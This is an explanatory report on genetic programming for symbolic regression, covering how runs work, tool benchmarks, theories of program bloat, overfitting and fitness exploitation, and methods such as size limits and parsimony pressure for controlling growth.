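# Genetic programming and its failure modes: what bloat, overfitting and fitness exploitation in symbolic regression predict for evolved AI systems

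## What are genetic programming and symbolic regression?

Genetic programming (GP) is a method for finding computer programs by repeated variation and selection. A computer generates a population of random programs, runs and scores each one, and builds new programs from copies of the better ones. It repeats the scoring and building with each new set of programs, usually for tens of rounds. People supply the building blocks and the fitness function, which computes the score, but they don't write the resulting program.

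Symbolic regression is the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points without specifying the formula's form in advance. GP is one of the most widely used methods for this. Much of what researchers know about GP's faults comes from symbolic regression, because formulas are small and easy to check.

### One run, step by step

GP usually stores a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. The tree for x(x + 1) has five nodes. Its root is a multiplication, with the leaf x on one branch and an addition with the leaves x and 1 on the other. Later steps cut and paste branches without checking whether they fit, so any branch has to work in any position. Many systems therefore redefine division so that dividing by zero returns 1 instead of crashing the program.

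The first generation is a few hundred or a few thousand random trees, almost all of them useless. The computer scores each tree on a set of fitness cases, which are inputs with known right answers. For a formula, it computes the output at every data point and adds up the errors.

The algorithm then chooses parents, most often by tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and takes the one with the best score. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes a version that draws twelve programs. The best of the twelve wins with probability 0.9; if it loses, the second best gets the same chance, and so on. Mediocre programs therefore sometimes become parents. In its plain form, a tournament uses only the order of the scores, so the margin between programs doesn't affect which one wins.

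Genetic programming creates new programs by crossover and mutation. Subtree crossover copies one parent and replaces a random branch of the copy with a random branch from a second parent. Mutation uses a single parent and can replace a random branch with a newly grown one (subtree mutation), swap one operator or leaf for another (point mutation), or keep only one branch (hoist mutation). Classical systems make about 90% of their children by crossover and only around 1% by mutation. The children form the next generation, and the process repeats until some program is good enough or time runs out.

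### Recovering x² + x from ten points

Suppose the data are the ten points x = 1, 2, …, 10 with y = 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, 42, 56, 72, 90, 110. They follow y = x² + x, but the computer is not given this formula. Two of the random trees are 8x and 8(x + 1), and both win a tournament. Brackets mark the nodes where crossover cuts.

```
 Parent A: x × 8       Parent B: (x + 1) × 8      Child: x × (x + 1)

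       ×                        ×                         ×
      / \                      / \                       / \
     x  (8)                  (+)  8                     x   +
                             / \                           / \
                            x   1                         x   1
```

| Program | Error at x = 1 | Error at x = 5 | Error at x = 10 | Sum over all ten points |
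|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A, 8x | 6 | 10 | 30 | 112 |
| Parent B, 8(x + 1) | 14 | 18 | 22 | 144 |
| Child, x(x + 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The child matches the target exactly, although it is written as x(x + 1) rather than x² + x. Many different trees compute the same function, and they all get the same score.

The cut was also lucky. Parent A has three nodes and parent B has five, which gives fifteen pairs of places to cut, and only this pair produces the right formula. One other pair produces x · x, whose error of 55 is still lower than either parent's. Four pairs reproduce the function of one parent or the other, and the remaining nine produce children worse than both. Mutation is just as disruptive. A point mutation that turns the plus sign of the perfect child into a minus gives x(x − 1) and raises the error from 0 to 110.

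### Searching for structure and constants together

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as ax² + bx + c, and searches only for the best a, b and c. Symbolic regression must also search for the form, and the two searches are hard to separate because a structure scores badly until its constants are right. In the example above, the tree c · x(x + 1) has the correct structure, but with c = 1.5 its error is 220, which is worse than that of the straight line 8x. A search that scored each structure only with its current constants would therefore discard the correct one.

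Early GP gave each constant leaf a random number and left selection to sort out the good ones, which drastically slows the search, according to the doctoral thesis *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025). Current tools mostly run a numerical optimiser on each candidate's constants. PySR, Cranmer's open-source library, repeatedly evolves a population for a while, simplifies its formulas by algebra, then tunes their constants. It simplifies only occasionally because some useful formulas can be reached only through redundant ones. For example, x · x − x · x equals zero, but a single mutation can turn it into x · x − x · y, which would no longer be possible if the expression had already been reduced to zero.

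Even with tuned constants the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can find the best formula efficiently in every case.

### Why people use it, and where it came from

The attraction is a result that a person can read, without having to commit to a model form beforehand. Cranmer points to Kepler, whose third law came out of thirty years of planetary observations and later led Newton to gravitation. The equation scientists adopt, on this view, is often not the most accurate one available but one that trades some accuracy for simplicity. PySR accordingly returns the best formula it has found at each size, counted in nodes, and leaves the choice to the user. (Whether evolved formulas are really as readable as their reputation is a matter of dispute.)

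A compact formula may also predict more accurately beyond the data it was fitted to. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of a cooling object's temperature. The polynomial matched those minutes closely but then predicted that the object would become colder than the room. PySR's formula for the same data stayed much closer to the true curve.

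Programs that look for laws in data are older than GP. In the 1970s, Pat Langley's BACON used hand-written rules to search for relations between variables, while John Holland was developing genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of symbols. Nichael Cramer proposed evolving programs as trees in 1985. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* turned this idea into a general method and applied it to formulas. The idea became known outside the field through Eureqa, a program that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used in 2009 to recover conserved quantities of a double pendulum from measurements of its motion.

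### Where the tools stand

The standard comparison of symbolic regression methods is SRBench, which started in 2021. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest version, which ran 25 methods thirty times each on 24 datasets. No method was best on every dataset. Three GP systems, Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, were among the strongest on the twelve datasets with no known formula, and most of the top performers tuned their constants. The other twelve datasets came from known laws and empirical relations in science. Only one method recovered a first-principles law from them, and it recovered just one, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the period and the brightness of pulsating stars.

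Two comparisons from 2026 put PySR near the top. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five symbolic regression tools on 1,000 secret formulas. PySR recovered about 29% of them, and gplearn, a plain implementation of classical GP, recovered about 5%. The other three recovered none, including Operon, a fast GP system that many in the field had regarded as the best. The main obstacle was length. On a set of physics equations, PySR found nearly all of those with one to three operators and almost none with more than thirteen.

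*SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tested 15 methods on 50 tasks and graded them on six scales. PySR came second on four of them. iMCTS, which explores formulas by tree search instead of evolution, came first for numerical accuracy. But a formula can fit the numbers almost perfectly and still be wrong. iMCTS scored only 42 out of 100 for matching the true formula, and the best method on that scale scored 48.

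Both 2026 tests used mostly default settings on benchmark problems, and the rankings can change in real use. *CMBolic* (2026) tried several tools for replacing slow simulations of the cosmic microwave background with formulas. PySR worked well only on datasets much smaller than the paper's, and only Operon was efficient enough to reach a reasonable fit. So PySR looks like the sensible first choice for finding a short law in a modest dataset, and Operon the one to try on large datasets.

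### Three ways to go wrong

This report covers three ways GP can fail while the score looks fine: bloat, overfitting and fitness exploitation. All three can happen in the small problem above. GP can also fail to find a good solution at all, but then the score is poor.

Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. For example, adding (x − x)(x + 8) to the correct tree x(x + 1) increases its size from five nodes to thirteen. The added part always equals zero, so the program is still correct on the ten points and everywhere else, but it is slower and harder to read.

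Overfitting means doing better on the cases used for selection than on new cases of the same task. Suppose the data had held only two points, x = 0 and x = 1, where the right answers are 0 and 2. The formula 2x fits both exactly, but at x = 10 it gives 20, and the right answer is 110. It was selected because two points were too few to rule it out, not because of bloat (it has three nodes and the true formula needs five) or faulty scoring. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (Nomura, Hamano and Ono, 2026) divides the risk into two parts, one from choosing among many structures, which is where 2x went wrong, and one from fitting the constants inside a structure.

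Fitness exploitation means scoring well through a gap between the fitness function and the intended task. Suppose the scoring code skips every point at which a program crashes and adds up the errors on the rest, and that division by zero causes a crash. The formula 1/(x − x) then crashes at every point, so it has no errors to add up and gets a perfect score. It is not bloated, because it has five nodes, the same as the correct answer. It has not overfitted either, because the same scoring code would give it a perfect score on any new set of points. Testing on fresh data with that code, the usual guard against overfitting, would therefore not catch it.

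A program can have any one of these faults without the other two, or have several at once. We check for bloat by counting the program's nodes, for overfitting by testing it on new data, and for fitness exploitation by examining what it does.

The examples do not establish whether each fault comes from GP's general principle of keeping whatever scores well or from its particular method of generating candidates, which uses trees and random cuts. If the principle is the source, any search that selects on a score should be prone to the same fault, however it produces candidates. A fault caused by the trees and cuts should fade when that method changes.

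Symbolic regression systems differ in how they produce new programs. Operon still uses the classical operators, which *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) lists as subtree crossover and the three mutations described above. By default, PySR uses crossover in about one step in a hundred and mutation in nearly all the others. Some systems depart further from classical GP by having a language model write the new programs, with no random cutting. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that code grew longer over the generations in one such system, which is a first hint that subtree crossover is not the only cause of growth. The question for each of the three failures is therefore how much of it comes from selection itself and how much from the trees and operators of classical GP.

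## Why do evolved programs grow without getting better?

In a typical run of genetic programming, the average program stays about the same size for several generations, then grows quickly while fitness hardly improves. Researchers began to report this in the early 1990s. Most of the evolved programs in Koza's 1992 book contained code that had no effect on the result, and Koza routinely tidied them by hand. Some growth is useful, since a run starts from small random programs that are often too short to solve anything. Bloat is growth without a matching gain in fitness, and in very large programs it can nearly halt the search.

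Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen explanations, and several of them can be true at once. Some apply only if programs are trees and crossover cuts them at random, while others require little more than variable-length programs and a fitness score.

### Growth needs selection

The simplest way to test whether selection causes this growth is to switch it off. In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), Langdon and Poli demonstrated bloat on the Santa Fe trail, a benchmark in which an evolved program steers an artificial ant along a trail of food. Their follow-up, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998), used mutation instead of crossover, compared runs with and without selection, and found that the tendency to grow came from selection. Walter Tackett had earlier found that growth rose with selection pressure and disappeared only when the search ignored fitness.

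These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the operators add more code than they remove with or without selection. They don't distinguish between the remaining explanations, because all of them involve selection.

Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee worked out how selection and size are connected when subtree crossover produces the children. If crossover treats both parents alike, it removes as much code as it inserts on average, so children are on average as large as their parents. The mean size can then shift only if selection picks parents that are larger or smaller than the average program. When a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, the size evolution equation takes this form:

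expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness

Cov is the covariance of size and fitness, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive when larger programs tend to score better.

For example, in a population of four programs with 10, 20, 30 and 40 nodes and fitness values of 1, 1, 2 and 2, the mean size is 25 nodes and the mean fitness is 1.5. The products of size and fitness are 10, 20, 60 and 80, with a mean of 42.5, so the covariance is 42.5 − 25 × 1.5 = 5. The expected growth in one generation is the covariance divided by the mean fitness, 5 / 1.5, or 3.33 nodes. The selection probabilities give the same answer. The two smaller programs each have a one-in-six chance of selection and the two larger ones each have a one-in-three chance, so the average parent has 28.33 nodes, 3.33 more than the population mean.

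This is a special case of a theorem that George Price published in 1970 about selection in general. Price's equation has a second term, for differences that arise between parent and child. Symmetric crossover makes that term zero, but an operator that tends to lengthen whatever it copies would make it positive, and programs could then grow even if size and fitness were unrelated. (Under tournament selection, "fitness" in the formula has to stand for a program's expected number of children.)

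Every theory of bloat must be consistent with the equation, but the equation doesn't explain why larger programs should score better when the extra code does nothing.

### Inert code as a shield

The oldest well-developed answer concerns introns, pieces of code that cannot affect a program's output. Most crossovers do damage. Nordin and Banzhaf measured the effects of crossover on a symbolic regression problem in *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995), using programs for a simple register machine stored as bit strings. In an early generation, the most common result of a crossover was a much larger error, and the next most common was no change. A cut that lands in an intron is harmless, so a program with a lot of intron code is more likely to have children that work as well as it does.

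Nordin and Banzhaf put this into an equation. Let f be a program's fitness, f̄ the population's mean fitness, p the probability that a program undergoes crossover, and d the probability that a crossover in effective code does harm. Then, approximately,

share of next generation = current share × (f / f̄) × (1 − p × d × effective length / total length)

Suppose a program undergoes crossover with probability p = 0.9, and crossover that hits effective code damages it with probability d = 0.8. A program of 20 nodes, all effective, keeps its behaviour with probability 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Adding 60 inert nodes raises that probability to 0.82, because only a quarter of the nodes are now effective. The padded program can then leave more working copies even if its fitness is lower. With a fitness of 8 it leaves 8 × 0.82 = 6.56, while an unpadded program with a fitness of 10 leaves 10 × 0.28 = 2.8. Nordin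 and Banzhaf call this product effective fitness.

The same fraction falls if the effective part gets shorter. Their equation therefore implies two pressures, one towards longer programs and one towards shorter effective code, which is why they wrote of "compression" even though programs in the field were visibly growing. The second pressure can remove useful code, because a program can gain an advantage by dropping a block that contributes only a little to its fitness. They also distinguished code that is inert for every valid input from code that is inert only on the current fitness cases and may affect the program's output on new data.

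Terry Soule and James Foster found support for the shield theory by changing crossover to keep a child only if it scored strictly better than its parents, and otherwise to pass a parent into the next generation. If inert code spreads because it shields programs from harmful crossovers, removing those crossovers should reduce growth, and growth did fall sharply. Sean Luke objected that the new rule filled each generation with copies of old programs, which could have delayed growth without removing its cause. Tackett's evidence also counts against the theory, because a less destructive form of crossover did not reduce growth. Tackett thought inert code spread merely because it sat next to useful code, which explains its survival better than its continual increase.

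A more direct test has to distinguish between two kinds of useless code. In x(x + 1) + (x − x)(x + 8), no edit to the branch x + 8 can change the output as long as the program multiplies that branch by zero. Researchers call such code inviable. The branch x − x is also useless, but changing one of its leaves would make the whole second half of the formula affect the output. Code like this is unoptimised, and it protects the program from harmful edits much less effectively.

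Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, marked the inviable code in each tree and barred crossover from cutting there, so that the code no longer protected programs from crossover. Inviable code became much rarer, but the trees kept growing, sometimes more than before. Inviable code therefore seems to spread because it protects programs, but trees of ordinary size can bloat without it.

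### Small cuts and large insertions

Soule also tried a milder crossover rule that kept any child that scored at least as well as its parents. Both rules reject damaged children, so the shield theory predicts little growth under either. But programs still grew a good deal under the milder rule, though less than with ordinary crossover. Only the milder rule keeps children that score exactly the same as their parents, which accounts for the difference between the two rules' results.

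Soule and Foster's explanation is removal bias. For a crossover to leave fitness unchanged, the branch it removes must usually lie inside an inert region, and such regions tend to be small and near the bottom of the tree. The inserted branch has no such limit. In (x − x)(x + 8), the first factor is always zero, so x + 8 is inert. A cut there removes one node or three, but the replacement can have three hundred. Children that keep their parents' fitness are therefore larger than average, and selection favours them over their damaged siblings, which makes the covariance in the size equation positive.

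Luke's objection about copied parents also applies to this experiment, but it looks weaker here. The strict rule improved fitness more slowly than the milder one, as Luke's argument requires, but faster than ordinary crossover, and it produced far less growth than either alternative. If copying had been holding the search back, it should have lagged ordinary crossover in fitness as well as growth. Soule and Robert Heckendorn later found that crossover did more damage when it removed a larger branch, while the size of the inserted branch hardly mattered, which is the asymmetry the theory depends on.

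Luke offered a more general version that doesn't depend on inert code. Changes deeper in a tree tend to alter its fitness less. Large trees have deeper nodes, so a random cut in a large tree is more likely to have little effect on fitness. A deep cut also removes only a small branch. In this account, the trees grow first, and inert code accumulates because large trees have room for it.

### More long programs than short ones

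Langdon and Poli started from the fact that almost any behaviour can be produced by far more long programs than short ones, and that a fixed fitness function gives all of these programs the same score.

With the operators +, − and × and the leaves x and 1, there are 144 different trees of five nodes, and six of them compute the target x² + x. There are 2,160 trees of seven nodes, and 56 compute it. The share of correct trees falls from about 4.2% to 2.6%, but their number grows more than ninefold. For several kinds of program, including trees and machine code without loops, there are proofs that the share stops changing once programs are long enough. Beyond that length, the number of correct programs grows exponentially, at the same rate as the total number of programs.

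Selection can find improvements early in a run, but they later become rare, and most new programs then score no better than their parents. Most of the programs that score equally well are long, so a search that moves among them will mostly find long ones. This argument doesn't depend on trees or crossover, so it should hold for any search that scores programs in a fixed way and lets their length vary.

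The surplus of long correct programs does not explain growth by itself, because crossover does not sample evenly from all correct programs. If every program in a population has the same fitness, the covariance between size and fitness is zero, and symmetric crossover is not expected to change the mean size, however many long solutions exist. The surplus can cause growth only through another mechanism, such as an operator that samples longer programs or a selective advantage for size.

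Langdon separated these two routes in 1998, again on the ant problem. Programs bloated under a mutation operator with no length bias. Under a length-neutral mutation, bloat disappeared in simulated annealing and hill climbing, which improve a single candidate at a time, but persisted in a population. Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes. Operators without a length bias tend to sample bigger trees, and competition within a population favours longer programs because they usually reproduce more accurately. The second cause is close to the shield theory, and here it operated without crossover.

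### Crossover's tiny children

The crossover bias theory, which Poli, Stephen Dignum and colleagues put forward in 2007, focuses on the small programs in the population. Crossover changes the spread of program sizes but not their mean.

In the x² + x example, the two parent trees, 8x and 8(x + 1), have a mean size of four nodes. Either can receive a branch from the other, which gives thirty possible crossings. These produce five children with one node, ten with three, ten with five and five with seven, so the mean size is still four. On the ten data points, the one-node children have errors of at least 376, more than twice the error of either parent. If selection removes them, the mean size of the remaining children is 4.6.

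Repeated crossover pushes program sizes towards a Lagrange distribution of the second kind, in which small programs greatly outnumber large ones, so every generation includes many new tiny programs. Very small programs can't solve most problems of interest, so selection keeps removing them. This makes the covariance between size and fitness positive, and the average program size grows even without inert code.

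A surprising result supports the theory. Capping program size, one of the most common remedies for bloat, sped up growth early in a run. The cap encourages small programs, which moves the population towards the distribution that, according to the theory, causes bloat. Populations that started close to that distribution also bloated more readily than those built in the traditional way.

However, the theory covers only subtree crossover. It can't explain growth in the ant experiments that used only mutation, and it should matter little in a system like PySR, which rarely uses crossover.

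### Growth after the problem is solved

Most of these experiments ran for about a hundred generations. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) studied what happens when runs continue much longer.

The task was the 6-input multiplexer, a small logic circuit in which two inputs select which of the other four to pass on. The six inputs have 64 possible combinations, so a perfect program scores 64. Programs were trees of AND, OR, NAND and NOR gates. The population was 500, each parent won a tournament of seven, and every child came from subtree crossover without mutation. Runs could last 10,000 generations but stopped early if any tree reached a million nodes. The first run got to generation 5,355.

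In that run every program had a perfect score by generation 312, yet the trees kept growing for thousands of generations. The size equation predicts growth only when scores differ, and in most generations they did, because crossover kept breaking programs. Only a third of the later generations consisted entirely of perfect programs, while 28% contained one broken program and 18% contained two. One broken program in a population of 500 will be in about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments in a generation, and in practice it loses them all.

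The broken programs were mostly small. Langdon examined 6,695 of them from a typical run and found that in 90% of cases the parent that had supplied the root was smaller than the population's average. Removing a single broken tree that is 50,000 nodes smaller than the rest raises the mean by about 100 nodes. This effect is weak, and the trees shrank in many generations, but over thousands of generations it was enough to make them grow.

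The part of each tree that affected its output hardly changed. One typical tree at generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 were effective. A tree from generation 500 had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 were effective, and the effective parts of the two trees looked similar. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes. All the effective code in the population fitted into 721 positions around the root, and almost every tree had the same 82 effective nodes.

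Introns in the strict sense were too few to explain why crossover so rarely broke a program. Most of the protection came from constants, which are branches whose output is the same for all 64 inputs. Constants are easy to build with logic gates, because an input ANDed with its own inverse is always 0. Over the 500 generations after the first convergence, 99.6% of children differed from their parent only below a constant, and fewer than two of these per generation, about 0.4%, were broken. Of the remaining children, about two per generation, an average of 0.8 were broken, or about 40%.

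This revives the shield theory in a modified form. Luke had found that unoptimised code protects trees poorly, and a constant is unoptimised code because some edit below it could always change its value. But in a tree with hundreds of thousands of nodes, a random edit almost never does. Langdon also checked whether the trees carried spare copies of the solution, which would also help them survive crossover. They averaged fewer than a handful each, too few to matter.

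The results suggest that bloat has a limit. Suppose a tree's effective core has 497 nodes, the average in the first run. A random cut hits the core with probability 497 divided by the size of the tree, and there are 500 cuts per generation. Once the trees are larger than 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes, crossover hits the core less than once per generation on average. Selection then has almost nothing to remove, and the mean size drifts at random. If it falls far enough, crossover starts breaking programs again and growth resumes.

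To test this, Langdon ran ten populations of only 50 programs for 100,000 generations with no size limit. The formula predicted a limit of about 25,000 nodes. The largest tree in each run reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of the run the average tree had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of that maximum. Over all ten runs, the median of the mean tree size was 42,507 nodes. So the formula roughly predicts the size to which trees keep returning, but not their maximum size, which was more than a hundred times the predicted limit. The test is limited because only two of the ten populations ever solved the problem, and the prediction assumed a core size that nobody had measured in these populations.

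### Why deep changes vanish

The protection that constants give is an extreme case of the information loss that occurs in nearly all computation. If an addition outputs 8, its inputs may have been 3 and 5, or 2 and 6, and you can't tell which from the output. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and returns at most 32. A change deep inside a tree can therefore disappear at any operation between it and the root, which software engineers call failed disruption propagation.

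Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often an error inside an evolved program fails to change its output. Ten populations of 50,000 programs evolved for 1,000 generations, with no limit on size, to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. Langdon took one highly evolved tree from each population. At each node, on each of the 20 test cases, Langdon replaced the computed value with a random integer and checked whether the tree's final output changed. Of the 9,743,720 errors injected, 99.7% had no effect on the output.

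A second version of the experiment instead added 1, the smallest possible error, to the value at each node. The table shows those results for the ten trees. The last column is each tree's size multiplied by the share of its nodes where the error changed the output on at least one test case.

| Tree size (nodes) | Depth | Total error on the task | Nodes where adding 1 changes any output | Number of such nodes |
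|---|---|---|---|---|
| 771 | 33 | 0 | 7.523% | 58 |
| 4,347 | 160 | 10 | 1.449% | 63 |
| 23,289 | 220 | 184 | 3.010% | 701 |
| 23,377 | 360 | 0 | 0.137% | 32 |
| 35,727 | 425 | 0 | 0.073% | 26 |
| 51,697 | 626 | 0 | 0.056% | 29 |
| 53,305 | 485 | 0 | 0.032% | 17 |
| 77,479 | 454 | 632 | 0.253% | 196 |
| 86,035 | 663 | 20 | 0.114% | 98 |
| 131,159 | 449 | 130 | 0.127% | 167 |

The number of sensitive nodes has little to do with the size of the tree. The five trees that solved the task exactly have between 17 and 58 sensitive nodes, whether the whole tree has 771 nodes or 53,305. All five trees with errors have more. Ten trees are a small sample, but the pattern fits Nordin and Banzhaf's idea that effective code comes under pressure to be short.

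The size of the injected error made almost no difference either, and the operations that stopped it explain why. Among errors that disappeared at the same node on all 20 test cases, a fifth were erased by multiplication by zero, which returns zero whatever the other number is. The rest disappeared at a special function that looks up the program's answer to an earlier test case and returns the same default value for any invalid request, whether slightly or wildly invalid.

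An error's chance of surviving fell exponentially with the number of operations it had to pass through, at a rate between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5). Each extra level stopped between 18% and 28% of the errors that reached it, and 14 to 23 levels reduced their number a hundredfold. Most errors that reached the output had started within four to nine levels of the root. Deep changes should therefore do little to fitness, as Luke observed.

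This robustness can arise without selection. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon (2022) generated random polynomials with 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications and traced small changes through them. Even with 1,501 test cases, changes deep in a tree seldom affected fitness, because rounding in 32-bit arithmetic erased their effects. A large tree is therefore hard to damage simply because it is deep, and selection will favor such trees in any population where most changes are harmful.

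Very deep programs are hard to improve. When most changes never reach the output, the fitness function can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and the search becomes undirected. Langdon (2021) draws this conclusion in *Evolving Open Complexity* from runs of up to a million generations and trees of more than a billion nodes. The paper proposes replacing the single deep tree with many shallow programs side by side, so that most places where a mutation can occur are within 10 to 100 levels of a value the fitness function can measure.

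### Which causes would survive without subtree crossover

| Cause of growth | Needs subtree crossover? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover bias | Yes | Random swaps of branches that keep producing tiny, unfit programs |
| Removal bias | No, but it needs branch replacement | Removed branches that must be small to be harmless, and inserted ones of any size |
| Protection by inert or deep code | No | Changes that usually do harm, and room for code that absorbs them |
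| Surplus of long programs | No | Variable length, a fixed score, and variation that can reach the longer versions |

Of the four explanations, only crossover bias is specific to subtree crossover. Removal bias would also operate under subtree mutation, which also replaces branches.

The mutation experiments with the ant aren't the only evidence that the other two causes are general. Programs written as lists of instructions also bloat, although Markus Brameier and Banzhaf traced most of that growth to changes that had no effect on fitness, not to a defence against harmful ones. In 2002, Banzhaf and Langdon simulated populations that contained no programs. Each individual was just a fitness value, a length of active code and a length of inactive code, and a mutation with no size bias altered the lengths. The simulated populations still behaved in several ways like real GP runs. The model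 leaves out nearly everything about how programs work, so it can't prove that the same causes operate in both, but it is evidence that trees don't cause all of the growth.

If a language model writes the new programs, crossover bias should disappear. Removal bias should fade as far as the model edits code deliberately instead of replacing random branches, and protection should weaken if fewer edits do harm. Long programs will still outnumber short ones. The second term in Price's equation also remains, and it will be positive if the model tends to add more code than it deletes.

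## How can growth be controlled, and what does control cost?

According to the size evolution equation, symmetric crossover makes the average program grow only if selection favours larger programs. Most remedies therefore keep large programs out of the population or lower their chance of becoming parents. Others change the operators or shorten programs afterwards. All risk blocking useful growth too.

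### Limits on size and depth

The simplest remedy is a fixed limit. In Koza's version, the system builds a child as usual, measures its depth, and substitutes a copy of a parent if the child is too deep. The drawback is that this favours parents close to the limit. Their children are often too deep, so the system copies the parents unchanged, and the copies fill the population. According to *GP Theory and its Applications* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008), a depth limit produces bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while a size limit produces stringy trees close to the maximum number of nodes.

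Giving oversized children a fitness of zero, or discarding them and trying again, avoids the extra copies. The user still has to choose the size limit. Poli, Langdon and McPhee suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%. For x² + x, which needs five nodes, the limit would be roughly 8 to 15 nodes. On a real problem the size of the smallest solution is unknown, and a limit that is too low excludes every correct program.

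A dynamic depth limit usually starts at the depth of the deepest tree in the first generation. The system rejects any deeper child unless it is the best program found so far, in which case the limit rises to that child's depth. Some versions also lower the limit when a new best program is shallower. In early tests on a small regression problem and a parity problem, this limit kept trees small without making good solutions harder to find. Limiting the number of nodes in the same way was less successful.

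### Charging for every node

Linear parsimony pressure subtracts a fixed amount, c, from a program's fitness for each node. When the score is an error, it adds the penalty instead, so the system minimises error + c × size. The table shows the effect of three values of c on programs for the x² + x problem, including the correct formula padded with inert code.

| Program | Nodes | Error | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 100 | Total, c = 200 |
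|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 376 | 377 | 476 | **576** |
| 8x | 3 | 112 | 115 | **412** | 712 |
| 8(x + 1) | 5 | 144 | 149 | 644 | 1,144 |
| x(x + 1) | 5 | 0 | **5** | 500 | 1,000 |
| x(x + 1) + (x − x)(x + 8) | 13 | 0 | 13 | 1,300 | 2,600 |

A weak penalty is enough to favor the correct formula over its padded version. Once c exceeds 56, the straight line 8x scores better than the correct formula, and above 132 the constant 8 scores better than both. These thresholds depend on the scale of the score, so a coefficient that works on one problem may not work on another. If the fitness function used the average error over the ten points instead of the sum, the thresholds would fall to 5.6 and 13.2.

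Too strong a penalty can ruin a run, because the population converges on tiny programs and has little left to build from. Soule and Foster (1998) found that such failures explained the poor average results of parsimony pressure and hid its success in other populations under the same kind of penalty. An average over runs can make the method look mildly harmful when it works well in some runs and fails badly in others.

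### A penalty that holds the average steady

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived the coefficient from the size evolution equation. If adjusted fitness is f − c × size, the equation becomes

expected change in mean size = (Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size)) / mean adjusted fitness

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It appears because the covariance of size with itself is its variance. The expected change is zero when

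c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

In the earlier example, four programs had sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitness values 1, 1, 2 and 2. The covariance was 5. The sizes differ from their mean of 25 by 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) / 4 = 125, and c = 5 / 125 = 0.04.

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Adjusted fitness | Chance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.6 | 30% |
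| 20 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 30 | 2 | 33.3% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 40 | 2 | 33.3% | 0.4 | 20% |

Without the penalty, the average parent has 28.33 nodes. With it, the average is 10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.2 = 25, the same as before selection.

The coefficient is the slope of the best-fit straight line through a plot of fitness against size, so the penalty removes the average advantage of being larger. It can still heavily penalize individual programs. The 40-node program is twice as fit as the 10-node program but now has a smaller chance of selection. Raising c to 0.05 would reduce the expected mean size to 20 nodes, but the 40-node program would then have an adjusted fitness of zero and no chance of selection.

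Program sizes and scores change during a run, so the system recalculates c in every generation. If smaller programs score better, c becomes negative and the method rewards larger programs. A variant of the formula makes the average program size follow any schedule the user chooses. On the 6-input multiplexer, Poli and McPhee held the average near 150 nodes for 500 generations, made it oscillate between 100 and 200, and made it rise by one node per generation. The method controls size precisely, but the user still has to work out which size the problem needs.

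### Preferring smaller programs without a coefficient

Lexicographic parsimony pressure uses size only to break ties. If two programs in a tournament have the same fitness, the smaller one wins. It would choose x(x + 1) over the padded version, which has the same error, but it never picks a less accurate program because it is smaller. A program that lowers the error by 0.001 with a thousand extra nodes therefore still wins. In symbolic regression, where errors can differ by tiny amounts, exact ties are often too rare to stop growth. A common fix is to sort programs into groups of similar fitness and treat each group as tied.

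Double tournament favors small programs even when fitness differs. The system first runs several tournaments on fitness, then compares the winners on size. The smaller program wins the size round with a set probability, such as 0.7, because always choosing it would put too much weight on size. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them has no effect, but the user still has to choose the probability.

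In *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006), Sean Luke and Liviu Panait tested nine ways of controlling bloat, each combined with a depth limit, on four standard problems: the artificial ant, an 11-bit multiplexer, 5-bit parity and symbolic regression. Combining a depth limit with pressure against large programs generally worked better than either alone. Some methods did well only on particular problems, while others had settings that worked on all four.

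Pareto selection treats error and size as separate goals. A program beats another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. In the penalty table, no program beats 8, 8x or x(x + 1), so these three form the Pareto front. The padded formula loses to x(x + 1), and 8(x + 1) loses to 8x. Pareto selection doesn't require choosing how much accuracy a node is worth, but it ranks the constant 8 alongside the correct formula because nothing smaller exists. Without some way to preserve variety, tiny programs can take over the population.

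The Tarpeian method assigns a fitness of zero to a randomly chosen share of the larger-than-average programs, without running them. Suppose a large population has the same mix of sizes and fitness values as the four-program example. Discarding half of the 30- and 40-node programs halves their total fitness, and the average parent again has 25 nodes. Poli (2010), in *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming*, adjusts the discarded share during the run to control the average program size.

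The Tarpeian method saves computing time by discarding some large programs, which are usually the slowest to run, without evaluating them. The drawback is that it can discard the best program.

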